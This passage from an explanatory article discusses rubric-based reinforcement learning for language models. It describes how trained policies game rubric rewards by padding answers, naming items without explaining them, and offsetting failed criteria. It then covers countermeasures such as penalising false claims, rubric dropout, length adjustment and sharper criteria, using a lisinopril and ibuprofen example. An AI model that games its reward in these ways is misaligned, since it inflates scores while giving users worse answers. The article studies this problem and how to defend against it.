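One of their comparisons casts doubt on this. They also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 26,162 answers from RubricHub, the source of the medical rubrics. Each answer was the best of six by rubric score. This model had about the same coverage as ProRubric, around 35, but its appropriateness was 66.3, 12 points above the untrained model's. A model of this size can therefore improve on both measures, so the trade-off is not inherent in the questions or the model.

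Two differences between imitation and reinforcement learning could explain this. A more capable model may have written the answers, and the small model might never have found such answers by trial and error. Picking the best of six answers is also mild optimization. It allows a KL divergence of at most 0.96 from the model that wrote them, which leaves less room to exploit the rubric than hundreds of training steps do. However, imitation lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points.

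A better explanation, also from the researchers, is that the groups' points are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by meeting others, and extra material can still raise the score. In the lisinopril example, the long answer would win again if the danger group were worth 40 points and the further advice 60. The results with the drift penalty support this explanation, because the penalty limits how far the policy can go in adding material. With ProRubric and the penalty, coverage rose by 3.9 points and appropriateness fell by 6.1, a much smaller loss than without the penalty.

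### Where rubrics have worked better

The damage varies a lot by subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a comparison of four subjects, using a weighted sum in each and four general criteria for appropriateness. Two judges also compared answers without seeing a rubric:

| Subject | Change in appropriateness | Untrained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
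|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |

The percentages leave out ties. Rubric training clearly improved writing, though the researchers don't know why. In science, the answers became more complete but less focused, and the judges disagreed almost entirely about the same answers. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the user wants. A researcher collecting every known method might welcome the longer answer.

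Science rubrics were also harder to satisfy by only naming items. They tend to require a derivation or a particular result, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases, compared with 37 of 300 in medicine. This is encouraging for criteria about mechanisms, which can likewise require the steps of an explanation.

Another improvement is to score a false claim below a missing one. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion +1 if the answer gets it right, 0 if it leaves it out and −1 if it gets it wrong. In an ordinary rubric, where wrong and missing both score 0, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. With three possible scores, a claim that has a probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the claim is more likely right than wrong.

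This change raised the score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, from 32.7 to 36.4. The full method also keeps only criteria that three different language models proposed independently, and breaks ties by having a judge compare answers in pairs. It raised the score from 6.3 before training to 39.0. These gains are large, but the test uses lists of criteria, as the training does. On five medical tests with fixed answers, the average rose only from 53.9 to 54.3. These scores don't show whether the model learned to communicate its knowledge better or mainly to cover more criteria.

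A rubric is also harder for a policy to exploit if it keeps changing. *Rubric Dropout* describes a method that removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, the same ones for every answer to a prompt. In the medical experiment described earlier, removing half of the criteria raised average quality late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. In science, it rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. A method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the sampled answers scored 27.0% in medicine, which was worse than using the full rubric unchanged.

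Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together solves this and improved the results further.

Dropout slows the decline but hardly raises the peak. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak of 31.2% would have given a slightly higher score than the late average with dropout. Finding the peak normally takes an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need one. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. In all their runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

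Developers can also adjust test scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) does this for HealthBench, because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. The adjustment leaves the scores of 2,000-character answers unchanged and subtracts 2.99 points for every further 500 characters. GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher raw score than GPT-5 (64.2 compared with 63.1), but its answers were much longer (4,222 characters compared with 2,904). After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

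OpenAI estimated the penalty by running its own models at different levels of verbosity, so it may not suit other models. Answers of 11,700 characters, like those of the model trained on a weighted sum, would lose 58 points, which is more than that model's whole score. The penalty can also take away credit for useful detail, as length-controlled win rates can.

### Criteria for the lisinopril question

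These results suggest some rules for writing criteria. The first is to ask for the claim itself rather than the subject. Fan and Yoon point out that an answer can meet "considers the patient's location" just by noting that regions differ, while "asks for the patient's location" requires a question. For the lisinopril question, the same approach gives:

| Tempting criterion | What could meet it | Better criterion |
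|---|---|---|
| Mentions the kidneys | The vague answer, which says the drugs may affect "the kidneys and general health" | Says that the combination can cause sudden kidney failure |
| Considers the user's other medicines | "Your medical history plays a role" | Says that taking a diuretic raises the risk |
| Recommends professional advice | The refusal | Tells people at higher risk to avoid ibuprofen unless their doctor agrees |
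| Explains the mechanism | The jargon answer | Says that ibuprofen stops the vessels into the filters from widening, that lisinopril stops the vessels out from narrowing, and that the pressure can drop as a result |
| Answers the question thoroughly | The padded answer | Says within the first two sentences that people on lisinopril can often take ibuprofen for a few days |

The criterion for the mechanism has three parts, and judges often give full credit when an answer meets only one part of a criterion like this. The judge should therefore check each part separately and quote the words that meet it, so that a program can award points only if all the parts are there. ProRubric has the judge give one verdict on a whole group, which may lead to the same error.

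A reasonable set of weights would be 50 for the danger (the first three criteria), 30 for the direct answer and 20 for the mechanism. Borrowing from Zhu and colleagues, a group earns its full weight if it is complete, 0 if something is missing and minus its weight if it contains a false claim. The answers from earlier would then score:

| Answer | Danger | Direct answer | Mechanism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
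| Target answer | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Target answer with the mechanism scrambled | 50 | 30 | −20 | 60 |
| The bare 14-word claim | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Padded answer, which makes that claim in its fifth sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague, jargon, hedged or refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong | −50 | −30 | −20 | −100 |

No experiment has tested this combination. A policy could give the target answer and then add 2,000 words of background without losing a point, so the rubric also needs a criterion against that. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added the same criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with a weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, and coverage did not fall.

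That criterion discourages clutter but does little to protect the warning about diuretics, so it can't replace the specific ones. The judge marked it unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. The figure rose to 81.7% when the researchers added terms from the rubric, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence.

Before training, the developer can repeat Fan and Yoon's deletion test on the target answer by removing the words about diuretics. If the danger group still gets its 50 points, the judge has failed to detect the deletion, and rewording the rubric may not be enough to fix that.

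Fan and Yoon also pair each training prompt with a version that changes one important fact, and give each version its own rubric. The ibuprofen and acetaminophen questions from the earlier test of warnings would make such a pair. A policy that warned about sudden kidney failure in both answers would gain 50 points on the first and lose 50 on the second.
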